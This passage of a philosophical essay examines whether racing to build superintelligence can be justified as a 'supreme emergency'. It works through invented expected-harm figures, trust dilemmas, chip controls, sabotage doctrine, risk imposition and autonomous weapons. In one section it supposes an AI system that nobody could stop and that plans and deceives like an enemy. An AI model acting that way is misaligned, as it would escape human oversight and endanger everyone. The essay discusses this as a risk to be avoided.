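The argument is much weaker against Anthropic's paper, which does not predict a single decisive breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence. They rule out citing a decisive advantage as the reason a state must race and then ignoring that advantage when discussing the risks.

It also matters who would cause the disaster. Walzer accepted the British plea of 1940 because the Germans threatened the disaster, and rejected Truman's because the Americans were threatening it themselves. The AI race argument involves both kinds of threat. If China used AI to conquer other countries, China would be responsible. If an American company lost control of its own system, the company would be responsible, and it could not cite that disaster as its reason for building. Part of the danger from China would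 also be a response to the American project. Chinese leaders have reason to see a threat in Amodei's 2024 hope that military superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente would damage American security whatever one thinks of American values. He believes people are closer to building such a system than to knowing how to control it, so the race would end with the machine in control rather than the United States or China. He may be too pessimistic about control. Amodei thinks disaster is neither inevitable nor even probable on first principles, but he regards it as a real risk, and a race would increase it.

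### Working out the odds

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that thinks Chinese domination is as bad as losing control will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If Chinese domination were only a third as bad as human extinction, and accounted for the whole 20% risk, holding back would be the better choice.

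The general rule is that building reduces the total expected harm only if

*fall in the chance of rival domination × badness of domination > rise in the chance of uncontrolled catastrophe × badness of that catastrophe.*

The table works through an example with invented figures. It counts an uncontrolled catastrophe as 100 units of harm and rival domination as 50.

| Choice | Chance of rival domination | Chance of uncontrolled catastrophe | Expected harm |
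|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back alone | 20% | 5% | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Race | 8% | 10% | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Both sides slow down under an agreement that holds | 10% | 3% | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Racing cuts the chance of domination by 12 percentage points, a benefit of 6 units, but raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 points, a harm of 5 units. Racing therefore passes the test when compared with holding back alone, but the situation falls far short of a supreme emergency.

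The most obvious reason is that the test compares only two choices, and an agreement would be better than either. Nobody can be sure of getting one. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of success, with an expected harm of 8 if it succeeds, and that a failed attempt loses enough time to leave the expected harm at 16. Trying still gives an average expected harm of 12.8, compared with 14 for racing. With these figures, an agreement is worth trying for if the chance of success is above 25%.

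The test also doesn't depend on how terrible the danger is. If domination were a loss of half a unit and catastrophe a loss of one, racing would pass the test just as easily. A firm could use the same calculation to decide whether to rush out a new brake before a competitor sold a worse one. For Walzer, only an exceptional kind of disaster creates an emergency, whatever the result of the calculation.

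The margin is also very thin. If domination were 40 units of harm instead of 50, the benefit of racing would fall from 6 to 4.8, which is less than the harm of 5. Nobody knows any of these quantities well enough to tell 40 from 50. A threshold deontologist wants the harm averted to be many times the harm done, and Nagel wanted near certainty, but the ratio here is 6 to 5 and is based on guesses.

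Finally, the figures describe a choice made by a whole country, but often a company is choosing. Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If so, most of the 12-point fall in the chance of Chinese domination would happen without any single American company. If a company's own work lowered that chance by one point and raised the chance of a catastrophe by one point, it would prevent half a unit of harm and cause a whole one. The company might still do good by being more careful than its competitors, but that argument is about how it behaves, and many of those competitors are American too.

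### Agreements, chip controls and sabotage

Walzer does not allow an emergency exemption while other means remain, so advocates of racing have to explain why an agreement would fail. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He distinguishes arms control that leaves each side secure from arms control that does not. In the 1980s the Americans and the Soviets could reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and cheating by keeping a few more would have made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, each side would know that the other could win by cheating.

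Katzke and Futerman reply that this gets the incentives wrong. In the "prisoner's dilemma" of game theory, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. They think AI is closer to a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

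With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in two. Aschenbrenner in effect places a high value on winning alone, because he believes a careful winner could keep control. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth very little, because a winner would probably face war, lose control or lose its democracy.

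Either way, each side would want to see what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary AI and would be separate from the wider economy. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because the most advanced models are now commercial products, and a data centre that serves customers can also train the next generation of models. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are used for. An agreement might therefore have to limit total computing, which would require both sides to give up more.

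In July 2026 a conference at the Vatican endorsed this general approach. Its declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible through verification and testing. It also says nobody should start fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, without the means to monitor and halt it. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the participants also wanted a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear weapons operations. The declaration is not binding, but its signatories asked both sides to slow down, so the objection that China would carry on alone does not answer their proposal.

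Some alternatives to racing need no agreement with China. Amodei's first recommendation is to stop selling it advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he says may be the single most important measure. This resembles the Allied attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water plant, which also denied a rival its materials, but chip controls don't kill anyone. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against AI weapons, so chip controls cannot fully replace an American lead. But if they can delay China by years, they weaken the claim that the Americans must race.

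Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think each great power can already sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, no state needs to race out of fear that a rival will get superintelligence alone.

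One objection to the proposal, raised by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, is that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to a breakthrough. They could miss a real one, or attack because of one that never happened. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an advance in software may leave no trace outside the building. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Still, the proposal weakens the claim that a government can only race or submit.

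Amodei's own change of position is perhaps the best evidence that this claim was too strong. In January he wrote that he could not see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop, but by September he was asking the industry to slow down, even though the technology had not become less valuable to China. A leader who has recently changed his mind about the alternatives is not in Churchill's position in 1940, when nobody in the Cabinet could have negotiated a joint slowdown with Hitler.

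### An emergency with nobody to fight

Uncontrolled AI might itself be the emergency. Supreme emergencies usually involve an enemy, but Walzer's two conditions do not require one. In "Emergency Ethics" he says an emergency exists when "our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger", and a plague or an asteroid could endanger them too. An AI system that nobody could stop would fall between an enemy and a natural disaster. It might plan and deceive as an enemy does, but it would have no country, conscripts or civilians of its own.

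The supreme emergency exemption permitted attacks on the enemy's civilians, but in the AI race there is no enemy side, so the people who might get hurt would be bystanders. If an epidemic is bad enough, for example, most people accept that a government may confine healthy people to their homes because they might be infected. Few would accept killing them, even if that stopped the disease sooner.

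Most of what a government would need to do about dangerous AI is less drastic than a quarantine. It could close data centres, forbid a company to train or release a model, or take control of its chips. Governments already ground unsafe aircraft without claiming an emergency. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that independent testers examine powerful models and that governments be able to block or withdraw any that pose an unacceptable risk (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). He explained in the essay that Anthropic had earlier asked only for openness about safety tests because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have missed them.

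The difficult case is a data centre in a country that refuses to close it. Bombing it would kill its staff and might start a nuclear war. Walzer allows leaders to do what is necessary in an emergency only if it does not cause an even worse disaster, and a nuclear war over a machine that might have proved harmless would be one. Orend's advice to countries in an emergency is useful, though he had human enemies in mind. He says they should take extreme measures only as a last resort, announce them publicly, ask other countries for help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. A government that followed this advice would negotiate for a long time before bombing the data centre.

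The doctrine gives even less support to a private person who attacks AI researchers. Elections, courts, protest and persuasion are still available, and hurting a few engineers would not stop the work.

Evidence of imminence was also missing at the start of 2026, when Amodei wrote that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Anyone who agrees with him should want that evidence as early as possible, and should want governments to be ready to act on it. One objection is that a sudden jump in AI ability might leave only weeks between the evidence and the disaster, in which case preparations would have to be made well before the danger was clear.

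If uncontrolled AI is the emergency, it mainly counts against racing. Britain could counter the danger of German conquest by building more aircraft, but a developer does not make an uncontrolled system less likely by hurrying to build one. The one serious reply from advocates of racing is that only a well-controlled AI could defend people against a badly controlled one. This would justify building carefully, and perhaps being first, if the builder had good reason to think its own system was the controlled one, but every developer is likely to believe that about its own system.

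### Risking deaths without intending them

Anscombe prohibits choosing to kill the innocent. Unlike the physicist who wanted the Allies to bomb German cities, the developers of a general AI system do not choose this, and they would regard any deaths as a disastrous failure. The absolute ban therefore does not apply to them directly, and they need no exemption from it.

A developer who knows that a system might kill people but does not bother to find out resembles Anscombe's arsonist, who does not care whether anyone is in the house. The comparison does not apply to a developer who takes every reasonable precaution, but precautions alone do not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

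People often impose risks on one another. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, and nobody expects her to get their consent. The risk is tiny, most pedestrians also benefit from cars, the law sets limits, and insurance pays the injured. A 10% chance of human extinction would differ in all these respects. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

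The Manhattan Project faced a small version of this problem. Some of its physicists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere could not ignite, but no calculation has yet ruled out the danger from AI. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

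Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme, and a state that cares only about its own survival would not share it. But Compton was thinking about people who had no part in the war. Everyone would bear the risk of dying in an uncontrolled catastrophe, but not everyone would benefit from an American victory. A developer might be able to justify the risk to someone in Taipei, who could otherwise face a Chinese army, but it is harder to see how the developer could justify it to someone in Nairobi or Shanghai. Adding up expected harm hides this difference, while Nagel's test of whether one can justify an act to the person it harms reveals it.

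A developer could pass the test if building lowered everyone's total risk, including the risk to the people of Nairobi, because it could then tell each of them so. Nobody could have said this to the people of Hiroshima, whom the Americans killed for the sake of others. Imposing a risk is therefore easier to justify than intentional killing, provided that building does lower everyone's risk and that someone other than the developer has checked this.

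In a November 2025 essay on why he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but expected to do more good by helping to shape Claude's character from inside. His choice resembles that of Williams's George, except that Carlsmith wanted to do the work well, not slow it down as George's colleague hoped George would. Someone can reasonably take such a job without believing that the company is right to race. But good work inside a company can also help it go faster, and an employee who joins for safety reasons needs to decide beforehand what would make him leave.

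### AI weapons and general systems

Some AI systems are weapons. The United States defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Galliott and Forge disagree about whether anyone should help design one.

Galliott thinks autonomous weapons could protect civilians. A missile might recognise the symbol of the Red Cross and abort a strike that its crew had ordered, and designers could program it to avoid schools and hospitals. He also thinks a ban would deprive states of a defence against other countries' autonomous weapons, and compares it with the treaty that forbids soldiers to use tear gas in war, which may leave them with only bullets.

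Forge replies that if everyone kept to a ban, nobody would need the defence. Critics of these weapons worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills civilians and nobody is to blame. Forge has little to add to this, because he thinks the wrong happens earlier, when a working weapon creates a new way of harming people, whether or not anyone has used it.

An autonomous weapon does not have to be indiscriminate, and one that could reliably tell a soldier from a child would be much easier to justify than the atomic bomb of 1945. Galliott's examples are therefore a good argument against a total ban on AI in weapons. But someone could also use such a machine to attack a hospital, just as they could use an accurate bomb. Amodei also worries that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing thousands of soldiers to obey. Norway's teachers could defy Quisling because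 he needed their cooperation, but someone with a drone army would need almost no one to cooperate.

Most of Forge's argument does not apply to general AI systems, because he holds designers responsible only for an artefact's primary purpose. A model made to write software and answer questions is more like a truck that a terrorist drives into a crowd than like a rifle. Forge's point about designs still applies, since anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it repeatedly for purposes its makers never intended. Anthropic similarly complains about Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can then remove the safeguards.

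The race argument makes it harder for developers to rely on this distinction. Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon people will ever have built. Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay compares a country with AI facing one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that describes its product this way to explain why it must hurry cannot also say that military use is incidental, like the terrorist's use of the truck. If military superiority is a main reason for building the system, Forge's objection to weapons designers also applies to the system's developers, and they need to answer it.
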